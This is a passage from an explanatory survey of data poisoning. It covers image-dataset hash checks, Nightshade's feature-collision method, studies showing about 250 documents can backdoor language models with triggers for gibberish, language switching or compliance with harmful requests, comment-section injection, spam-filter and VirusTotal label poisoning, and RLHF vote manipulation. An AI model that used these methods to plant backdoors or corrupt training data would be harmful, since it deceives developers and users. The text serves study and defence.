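Comparing each downloaded image with a hash recorded by the publisher catches any image that has changed since, but it also discards images with harmless changes. In CC-3M, a strict check would remove 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online, most of them probably resized or saved in another format. A perceptual hash, which stays the same under small changes, would keep more of them. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the researchers don't consider perceptual hashing a real defence.

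For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest saving the articles in random order. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo a malicious edit, so a snapshot spread randomly over 24 hours would include such an edit about 10% of the time. An attacker with many accounts could keep putting the edit back. Another option is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Volunteers catch 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding the snapshot delays its release, and someone must decide which editors to trust. Both measures help less in languages with few moderators, and neither stops an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

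Reviewers at the security conference that accepted the paper objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it exposes no new kind of flaw. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked these checks, which seems a sufficient answer.

Publishers have since adopted hashes, but only in part. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, released hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But the check is optional, and LAION made its hashes optional because many users would rather have the images a check would discard. Optional hashes can go unchecked. FaceScrub and PubFig both include hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for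 each dataset verified them. Three datasets released after the researchers first published their findings had no hashes.

LAION (2024) later replaced its largest list, LAION-5B, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child abuse images in it. The new version, Re-LAION-5B, is still a list of links, but it gives a hash of each image file beside the address, according to *RE-LAION-5B* from the German technology news site heise online. Hugging Face's *Access to this dataset has been disabled* directs people looking for one copy of the old list to the new one. A careful user in 2026 can therefore probably detect swapped images in the best-known image lists by checking the hashes, but this check is optional.

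### The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint advice on AI data with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to follow the advice, but doesn't require them to.

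NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) names both attacks and recommends most of the remedies above. It advises publishers of link lists to attach hashes and to download the images again periodically to check for changes. For snapshots, it recommends a random order or a freeze on edits until reviewers have checked them. It still describes Wikipedia's snapshots as happening at known times, which suggests that Wikipedia hadn't changed its process by then.

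Raw web crawls have no original to compare with and no moderators. For these, the agencies suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, and they advise organisations that can't check the data properly not to use it for now. Requiring many sites would make an attack more expensive, but it would presumably also discard most pictures that appear in only one place.

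An organisation should keep a record of its data's provenance, meaning where the data came from and who changed it. It should sign data on arrival and store every later change as a new signed entry in a database that nobody can rewrite. Before each training run it should check the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails. It should also ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that these contain no known compromised data. The provenance record helps an investigator trace a poisoned file to its source, but it can't show that the file was harmless when it arrived.

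That initial check is the weak point. At one second per image, one person would need about 158 years to look through five billion images, and even professional annotators miss most clean-label poison. Automated cleaning often relies on a small sample that someone has verified as clean, and it can fail badly if that sample contains poison. Han and colleagues cite a study of five such defences, all of which collapsed when less than 1% of the sample was poisoned. The agencies concede that filtering at web scale is "a best-effort endeavor".

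Their rule for recognising an attack on a running system is also doubtful. They say that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from ordinary shifts in its input, while abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attacker. But backdoors and targeted poisoning usually leave overall performance almost unchanged, so an operator relying on this rule would miss them.

### How Nightshade shifts a concept

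Hashes can't stop someone who alters an image before posting it, because the publisher would record the altered version as the original. Artists do this with Nightshade, a program from the University of Chicago. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program attacks text-to-image generators, which draw pictures from written prompts. A generator trained on enough altered pictures of dogs will draw something else, such as a cat, when asked for a dog.

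The obvious method is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. In the researchers' tests, 1,000 such pairs made the attack succeed over 90% of the time on well-known generators, but a filter that compares each picture with its caption caught 89% of the pairs. Nightshade hides the cat inside a picture of a dog instead:

1. It selects real captions that are strongly about dogs, along with the photographs that belong to them.
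2. It asks an open generator for "a photo of a cat" many times, which gives typical cats as the generator sees them.
3. It changes each dog photograph slightly until its features, as the generator computes them, nearly match those of one of the cats.

In the last step, the program looks for the change δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − p, 0)

F gives the features, x is the dog photograph and a is the generated cat. LPIPS measures the perceptual size of δ, as in the low-frequency attack on diffusion purifiers. The second term is zero while the change stays within the limit p and grows once the change exceeds p. The method is again feature collision, with an image generator as the target. A person sees a dog with a correct caption, while the generator learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. Altering one picture took 94 seconds on a graphics card.

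### How many altered pictures it takes

Shan and colleagues report successful attacks on image generators with about 100 altered pictures. They define the attack success rate as the share of generated pictures that a classifier assigns to the wrong concept. The rate was under 8% for unpoisoned generators, 70–80% with 50 altered pictures, and over 84% with 200. After an attack with 500 altered pictures, the researchers trained the generator on another 200,000 clean ones, and the rate was still 84%.

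Those small numbers of altered pictures depend on the test. Three of the four generators were already trained, and the researchers updated them with 100,000 new pictures. The word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions in LAION-Aesthetic, a common training set of 600 million pictures. At that rate, an update of 100,000 pictures contains about 100 that mention dogs, so 100 altered pictures would equal them in number.

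For a generator trained from scratch, the researchers found that the number of altered pictures needed to poison a concept grows in proportion to the clean data and averages about 2% of the clean pictures related to that concept. LAION-Aesthetic has about 624,000 pictures related to "dragon", so poisoning that concept would take about 12,500 altered pictures. Poisoning "portrait", which has nearly 20 million related pictures, would take about 400,000. These are rough extrapolations from a generator trained on only a million pictures, but they suggest that a single artist poses little threat to a company that trains from scratch on hundreds of millions. Many artists acting together could still affect its generator, and rare concepts are much easier to poison than common ones.

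The effect spreads to related words, so rewording a prompt doesn't avoid it. With 100 altered pictures aimed at one concept, the attack's success rate was 85% for that concept, 76% for its closest neighbours, and 5% for distant ones, which is no higher than for a clean generator. Poisoning 250 concepts at once made the generator's output close to noise. This took 100 altered pictures per concept, or 25,000 among 100,000 clean ones, which is a fifth of the training data.

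### Detecting and removing the alteration

Shan and colleagues tested several general-purpose defences against their own attack. One filter removed pictures that a clean generator found unusually hard to learn, and another removed pictures that didn't match their captions. Each caught 47% of the altered pictures and wrongly removed 10% of the clean ones. Enough altered pictures remained that the attack success rate fell by less than 5%. Replacing every caption with one written by a captioning model also had little effect, because the model still recognised the dog.

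In practice the filters would discard even more clean pictures for each altered one they catch than these figures suggest. With these error rates, the ratio is about 210 to 1 if one picture in 1,000 is altered.

A detector made specifically for Nightshade should do much better, but the researchers left building one to future work. Nightshade is a public program, so a developer can run it on any number of pictures and train a network on the original and altered versions. LightShed, which academic researchers presented in 2025, is designed to detect and remove such alterations. An artist can switch to an improved version of Nightshade for new work but can't update pictures that others have already copied.

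Shan and colleagues argue that detecting altered pictures would still serve the artist, because a developer who drops them all is doing what the artist wanted. This argument doesn't apply if the developer can remove the alteration and train on the picture.

### The artists' case and the objections to it

Artists who don't want developers to train on their work can add it to an opt-out list or use a notice on their website to ask crawlers to stay away. Developers don't have to respect either, and artists have no reliable way to find out whether they did. Shan and colleagues see Nightshade as a way to pressure developers to honor such requests. A developer who ignores them risks damaging an expensive model, and may decide that licensing the pictures is cheaper. Companies could also coordinate, for example by agreeing on which cartoon characters to poison.

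The main objection is that the harm also falls on people who took nothing from the artist. Anyone who uses a poisoned generator gets wrong pictures, and other artists' audiences may too. When the researchers poisoned "fantasy art", prompts that named the fantasy painter Michael Whelan also produced wrong pictures. A student who trains a small model on a public list of links may not know that the list includes work whose creators objected, and is less able than a large company to filter the list. Defenders of poisoning can answer that the publisher of the list should have respected the artists' wishes, but the student still ends up with the damaged model.

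The method is not limited to the artist's own subjects, and could also make a generator draw a competitor's product badly or associate an ugly image with a group of people. The researchers informed Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI before publishing.

The damage is easier to notice than a backdoor, because a user who asks for a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake. The developer can then return to an earlier version of the model. It is harder to tell how much Nightshade deters developers. People downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days, but the download count doesn't show how many altered pictures have reached a training set.

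## Poisoning the text that language models learn from

Developers of language models, like those of image generators, collect most of their training data from the web. A language model works like a classifier whose classes are the tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or parts of words). It reads a stretch of text and gives each possible next token a probability, using the same softmax function and loss as the three-pixel digit classifier. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, covers billions or trillions of tokens, most of which no person has checked. Post-training, a much shorter stage, then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

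Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1% in 2024. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker needs more poisoned text to attack a larger model, and the largest models look fairly safe.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient amount. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half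 and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and training-set size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then a long run of random tokens. A model that learns this pattern should write normally until the trigger phrase appears, then produce gibberish.

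The researchers measured gibberish with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 50 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably degraded at that level.

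With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed on all four model sizes. With 250, it succeeded on all four, raising perplexity by more than 200. In Anthropic's published charts, the rise at the end of training was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the other three. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 for all four. At 250 documents, the smallest model had the highest percentage of poison but the weakest backdoor, the opposite of what the percentage assumption predicts.

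The timing is also consistent with the attack needing a fixed number of poisoned documents. With 500 documents, the gibberish appeared in all four models between roughly 25% and 55% of the way through training, when each had trained on about 125 to 275 poisoned documents. By then, the 13-billion-parameter model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

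Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares those 250 documents with the number an attacker would need if success required poisoning 0.1% of the data.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
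| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

Poisoning 0.1% of Dolma, an open dataset of three trillion tokens, would take about 1.8 million documents. Writing 250 is much easier. A larger dataset also draws on more websites, so the attacker has more places to put poisoned documents.

The linear classifier with the corner pixel suggests why clean data does so little to dilute a backdoor. Clean images never change that pixel's weight, so it doesn't matter whether a thousand or a million of them come between the stamped ones. A rare trigger phrase is similar, because clean text almost never contains it. In a real network, though, the phrase shares its weights with everything else the model has learned, so clean text can weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data they are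 trained on.

They checked the pattern on a different behaviour with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published intermediate versions. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training for 300 steps on a mixture of clean and poisoned text, so that the trigger would make it switch from English to German. The attack success rate was the share of outputs that switched to German when the trigger was present. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success rates were similar across runs after the same number of poisoned examples. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into one training batch, perhaps because the model then takes fewer separate steps on poison. In a related run, the backdoored model's accuracy on eight standard tests changed by at most one percentage point, so those tests wouldn't have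 revealed the backdoor.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless questions with answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions containing a trigger, with compliant answers. They counted the attack as successful if the model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger but refused the rest. In one run with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't.

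Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. A backdoor that switched the language to German worked more than 80% of the time once the data held between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the total was 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The learning rate mattered more. With 1,000 examples, lowering it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

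"Near-constant" therefore describes only the effect of dataset size. The researchers also fitted formulas to their results. The formula for Llama predicts that 50% success takes about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000, so the number grows very slowly. These formulas are rough. The one for GPT-3.5 predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the team measured 50 to 90.

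The order of the data also matters. When the poisoned examples all came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the 100,000 clean examples that followed reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

### Limits of the result

Gibberish is one of the easiest behaviours to plant. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training, and nobody knows whether the number of poisoned documents needed for those behaviours also stays constant as models grow. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are probably much larger. The trend held over a 22-fold range in training data (43-fold counting the half-size run), so a sudden change just above that range is unlikely, but the trend may not hold at a hundred times the size.

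The attack also has to survive post-training. In a small test, Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate for GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 examples or fewer brought it almost to zero for Pythia. But this training targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to target. The researchers don't claim to have shown an attack that works from beginning to end.

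Anthropic adds that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting any particular page into a developer's training set, not producing enough documents, and that an attacker who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer. That is a fair point about such an attacker, but one who can only post text widely and hope some of it is collected benefits a lot from needing 250 documents instead of 155,000.

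### From a web comment to a training set

An outsider can control known sources through expired domains and well-timed Wikipedia edits, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining dataset. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a stranger's comment on a web page would end up in such a dataset. The estimate is the product of the comment's chances of passing each step.

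| Step | How they estimated it | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | Scan of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software extracts the page's text | Simulated on saved pages | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, such as limits on length and repetition | Dolma 3's filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | Dolma 3's filters | 40.4% |
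| The page passes the quality filter | Dolma 3's filters | 47.1% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages, and multiplying the pass rates of all the steps gives 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, an attacker would have to try about 192,000 pages (250/0.0013).

Most of those attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. An attacker who picked only pages with comment sections would need about 6,500 of them, so 192,000 overstates the work if such pages are easy to find.

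Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it is. The researchers measured how many pages have comments and ran the extraction and filtering software on altered copies, but they never posted on a live site, for good ethical reasons. In calculating the 0.13%, they assumed that every comment section accepts the attacker's text and that no moderator or spam filter removes it before the crawler arrives. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) let people post without an account. At that rate, an attacker without accounts would have to try about 850,000 pages. The estimate also relies on one developer's filters, and companies that don't publish theirs may use stricter ones.

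The inference from 250 documents to 250 comments is weaker still. The injected comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. It would take about 8,400 such comments to match the total poisoned text in 250 of those documents. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments inside longer pages would plant a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues tested a different effect. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the first company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without the poison did so a little over 50% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added.

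| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.1% of tokens poisoned | 0.1%, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

When 0.001% of the training text is poisoned, the effect grows with the size of the model, as one would expect if the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the text. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and a 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens, although the larger model had 11 times as much training text. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. The match is not always this close, as the 150-million model shifted by 16.0 points with about 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the 1.3-billion model shifted by 11.2 with 520,000.

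Post-training removed most of the shift in the larger models. The remaining 2.6-point shift is hard to distinguish from zero because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

### Poison Fountain and the Pravda network

Some people are already trying to poison language models. Poison Fountain, a project that Futurism reported on in January 2026, supplies corrupted text for AI companies' crawlers to collect, in order to make their models worse. An anonymous source told the technology site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), nobody had previously measured the output of text and code tools like this one. The study collects Poison Fountain's output and tests whether its code would pass the filters that the developers of StarCoder2, an open code-writing model, applied to their training data.

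The 250-document result is weaker support for Poison Fountain than it may seem. A backdoor needs few examples because clean text doesn't contain the trigger and so never contradicts the poisoned examples. Someone who wants a model to write worse code in general has to compete with all the correct code in the dataset. Khan and Abusaqer's random forest lost less than one point of accuracy with 20% of its labels wrong. A language model is a very different system, but general damage probably still takes far more poison than a backdoor.

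Poisoning may also harm people it was not aimed at. TechRadar's August 2026 article *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large AI companies filter their data heavily, while the specialised systems in hospitals and banks often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. It gives no measurements of poisoning's effect on either group's systems.

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that republish Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect they are meant for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. An academic study later that year found a rate of about 5%, with most cases on questions that few reliable sources covered.

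A chatbot can repeat a false claim because its model learned the claim in training, or because the chatbot has just found it through a web search. NewsGuard's percentage doesn't separate the two, but several of the chatbots linked to the network's articles, which suggests they found the claims by searching. The distinction matters because a company can quickly block a website from its search results, while removing a claim the model has learned may take more training.

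People easily confuse poisoned training data with false text that a model retrieves when it answers a question. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who published a made-up article naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini was repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, Gemini almost certainly retrieved the article rather than learning it in training, since a company can't collect new data, retrain a large model and release it within a day.

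A model that repeats the claim with web search switched off would be better evidence of poisoned training, provided the claim first appeared on the suspect sites and did so before the model's training data ended. Anyone can search for the text in open training data, but only the company can search the training data of a commercial model. Finding the text would still not prove that it changed the model, which may have learned the claim from news reports debunking it.

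### Filtering, deduplication and rewriting

Because the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, an attacker can make up for a filter by publishing proportionally more. If a filter catches 90% of an attacker's documents, the attacker has to publish 2,500 to get 250 through. If it catches 60%, an attacker who planned for exactly 250 ends up with 100, which failed at every model size. The developer can tolerate many false alarms, since losing 1% of good web pages matters little when there are billions. But the developer rarely knows how many poisoned documents the attacker published, and so can't be sure that fewer than 250 remain after filtering.

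In Graf and colleagues' simulation, standard quality filters discarded about 94% of the pages with injected comments. Most of these removals had nothing to do with the poison, because the same filters discarded 93% of the pages with their ordinary comments. The filters keep or discard whole pages, so a short false claim under a good article can pass along with the article. Removing duplicate documents had no effect in their test because two pages with the same comment are still different pages.

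Graf and colleagues suggest several ways to treat comments separately. Developers could strip them out before filtering or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. They could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and look more closely at text that visitors have added since. Stripping out comments would stop the attack they studied, but it would also remove useful discussions. Website owners can help by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post.

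Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether four kinds of poison survive the rewriting, using GPT-4o mini to rephrase between 257 and 310 documents for each kind.

| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
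| Repeating the user's text after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| False claim that one company is better | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting would therefore probably stop a backdoor like the one in the 250-document study, because an attacker would need about 20,000 documents for 250 to come through intact. Rewriting does much less against propaganda, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. The harmful answers also survived in 70% of documents, even though the trigger usually vanished. Rewriting every page of a large dataset takes a lot of computation, and it protects only the part of the data that the developer rewrites.

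### Finding or removing a backdoor after training

The detectors that worked on image classifiers don't transfer easily to pretraining text, which has no labels. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both compare examples that share a label. The poisoned share of the text can also be very small. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens are about one document in a million. Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures would then hold only if the poisoned and clean groups were about 2,500 standard deviations apart.

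Other methods inspect the finished model or users' prompts. Souly and colleagues describe filters that search prompts for unlikely strings of tokens, but real prompts also contain many odd strings, so these filters raise false alarms. Another approach tries to reconstruct the trigger by generating candidates or looking for suspicious neurons. Anthropic still thinks defenders have some advantage, because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model, but this helps only if the defender does inspect them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, considers a more serious case, in which poison gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty to whoever planted it. Such a system would behave normally in almost every test, so searching for gibberish would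 be useless.

Further training on clean data is the simplest remedy, and it helps to some extent. Nolan (2025) cites preliminary evidence in *Fortune* that continued training on curated data weakens poison. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiments, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. Three ways of mixing in the poison all gave almost perfect attack success at first, but the backdoors faded at different speeds. A high success rate straight after poisoning therefore doesn't predict how long the backdoor will last.

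Researchers disagree about whether post-training works better or worse on large models. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its bias after post-training, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 14%. Hubinger and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, when backdoors in larger models were more likely to survive safety training. Their models were much larger, and they planted the backdoors after pretraining. They also used a trigger, while Graf and colleagues' bias appeared in ordinary answers, where ordinary post-training examples can correct it. A triggered backdoor may stay inactive throughout post-training, leaving little to correct. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant a triggered backdoor during a large model's pretraining and then put that model through a company's full post-training.

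## Spam filters, ratings and other data supplied by users

Many systems keep learning from the people who use them. A spam filter updates when someone presses "spam" or "not spam", and a chatbot's developer may train the next version on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. An attacker can send such a system bad data repeatedly, watch what changes and adjust. The defender also gets repeated chances, since a company can undo a bad update or block an account. By contrast, someone who plants text for a language model's pretraining usually has to wait months for the model to come out, and may never learn whether the text reached it.

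In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that used its conversations on Twitter as training data. According to MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, users coordinated to feed it offensive material, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

### How added words shift a spam filter

A Bayesian spam filter learns by counting how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, for example in 100 messages of each kind.

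| Word | Share of spam with it | Share of legitimate mail with it | Effect on the odds of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 30% | 5% | × 6 |
| pills | 20% | 1% | × 20 |
| meeting | 2% | 30% | ÷ 15 |
| Tuesday | 4% | 32% | ÷ 8 |

The filter starts from even odds and multiplies or divides them by a factor for each word. "Cheap pills" gets odds of 6 × 20 = 120 to 1, a 99% probability of spam. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "Tuesday", the odds fall to 120/(15 × 8) = 1, a 50% probability. A word that is equally common in both kinds of mail has no effect.

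Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that the only ways past such a filter are to add good words or use fewer bad ones. He had argued earlier that the best good words, such as friends' names and terms from work, differ for each recipient, so spammers can't guess them.

In 2004, John Graham-Cumming tested two attacks on POPFile, an open-source Bayesian spam filter. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that adding random words to a short spam message failed, with only 0.04% of the altered messages getting through. The other attack used one learning filter to get past another, and relied on a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender know when a message has arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through. That is far too many messages per victim to be practical, and the attacker gets no feedback if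 the mail program doesn't load remote images.

This attack only searches for words that the victim's filter already associates with legitimate mail, so it is closer to evasion than to poisoning. Poisoning starts when the filter learns from the attacker's messages. Suppose the attacker sends 50 spam messages that contain "meeting" and "Tuesday", and the user marks them all as spam. "Meeting" now appears in 52 of 150 spam messages, or 35%, and neither word is still evidence that a message is legitimate. A colleague's message with the words "cheap", "meeting" and "Tuesday" had a 5% probability of spam before the attack and now has 84%.

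In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd did this with common English words, as Graham-Cumming describes. The share of messages marked as spam that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other. A 2008 attack on the filter SpamBayes used a whole dictionary of words and made the filter unusable, even though the attacker controlled only 1% of its training messages.

Graham-Cumming also tried to dilute the bad words by sending a filter spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. The filter trained itself on every message it classified. In the example above, 1,000 such messages would cut the share of spam containing "pills" from 20% to 1.8%, and the filter would give "cheap pills" about even odds of being spam. In his test, 341,700 one-word messages got 101 of 3,417 real spam messages through.

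He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat. One reason was a 2005 paper by Lowd and Meek, who found that regular retraining stopped every attack they tried, even when the new training data contained poison. Retraining helps a filter catch spam padded with words typical of legitimate mail, but it also makes the filter more likely to flag legitimate mail containing those words. The dictionary attack exploited this side effect.

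### False reports at Gmail

Large mail providers learn from millions of users, so no single victim's vocabulary matters much. Spammers instead open many accounts and misuse the report button. Elie Bursztein, a security researcher at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

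He doesn't give the number of accounts or reports involved, or say whether any attempt let more spam through. His description is good evidence that real attackers try to poison classifiers, but it doesn't show that they succeed. Gmail combines its learned classifiers with a reputation system and other checks, so shifting one classifier may not be enough to get more spam through.

Attackers also use reports and ratings to harm others. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. Bursztein shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor.

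### Malware samples on VirusTotal

VirusTotal scans uploaded files with more than 70 antivirus engines and shares the results. Security companies and researchers use these results as labels when training malware detectors. Around 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that somebody had uploaded many samples within a short time. All had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The uploader had used a tool called metame to make variants of one file. Some variants didn't run, but antivirus vendors still classified them as that ransomware.

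The evidence therefore shows a large number of artificial samples with misleading labels. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* also states that the samples poisoned the data machine-learning models use to recognise this family, but it names no affected model and gives no measurements of any model from before and after the upload. Neither record identifies the uploader, who may have wanted to poison a model or may only have been testing the tool against antivirus engines.

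In *Trust Under Siege* (2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues got VirusTotal to label harmless files as malware. They added a tiny, well-known malicious file to Android apps, in a folder where it never runs. VirusTotal reported all 160 altered apps they uploaded as malicious, with an average of 13 of 62 engines flagging each one. Repackaging 20,284 apps without the extra file triggered no detections. The researchers then had VirusTotal delete their samples.

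They only simulated the next stage, in which such labels reach a detector's training data. When they set the detectors to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, mislabelling 1% of about 33,000 apps did modest damage. A neural network, for example, caught 88.3% of malware, down from 90.3%. At a stricter setting of 0.1% false alarms, its detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, though results at that setting varied a lot between runs.

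Targeting one app took much less poisoned data. Five near-copies of TikTok labelled as malware, 0.015% of the training data, made four of five detectors flag the real TikTok in every run at the 1% setting, and the fifth in 80% of runs. At the stricter setting, two of the five never flagged it. The copies were also altered lists of features, not real apps.

Deep k-NN, which removes an example if its nearest neighbours mostly carry a different label, didn't help at the 1% setting. With 100 copies of TikTok in the data, the attack still succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs, because the copies are each other's nearest neighbours and all carry the same wrong label. Requiring more engines to flag a file before counting it as malware would work better. A threshold of 20 engines would have excluded nearly all of the 160 apps, but would also miss real malware that few engines recognise.

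### Raters who train chatbots

Language-model developers pay people to write example answers to instructions and to compare pairs of answers. Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can poison the instruction examples. Developers usually use the comparisons to train a reward model to score answers as the raters would, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

An early experiment, *Best-of-Venom* (2024), added poisoned comparisons that favoured answers mentioning a chosen name positively or negatively. The chatbot then wrote several answers to each prompt, and the simulated developer trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. In the most extreme cases, at least 95% of test prompts produced the praise the attacker wanted after three rounds. Negative mentions were harder to plant and never reached that level.

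A rater who can't write answers can still poison the training data by choosing the worse of two. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this arguably the most realistic attacker, and gives a method for producing the same reward model with fewer flipped labels. Summarising work from 2024, *SAFER* (2025) reports that poisoning 0.5% of comparisons planted a backdoor and that flipping 0.3% of the labels could manipulate a model. Such low figures depend on choosing the right comparisons to flip. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that the effect of a flipped preference on the finished model is indirect and hard to predict, so a rater who sees only the assigned pairs would probably need to flip more of them.

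Users who vote on a chatbot's answers have even less control, because the chatbot writes the answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way around this limit in *LLM Hypnosis*. The attacker asks the chatbot to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then votes up the false statements.

The coin flip matters because users can upvote the false answer only when the model gives it. In a simplified case with two possible answers, where training raises the probability of upvoted ones, the average push towards the false answer is p · (1 − p), where p is its current probability. The push is 0.25 at p = 0.5. It is only about 0.01 at p = 0.01, where the false answer rarely appears, and at p = 0.99, where there is little left to learn.

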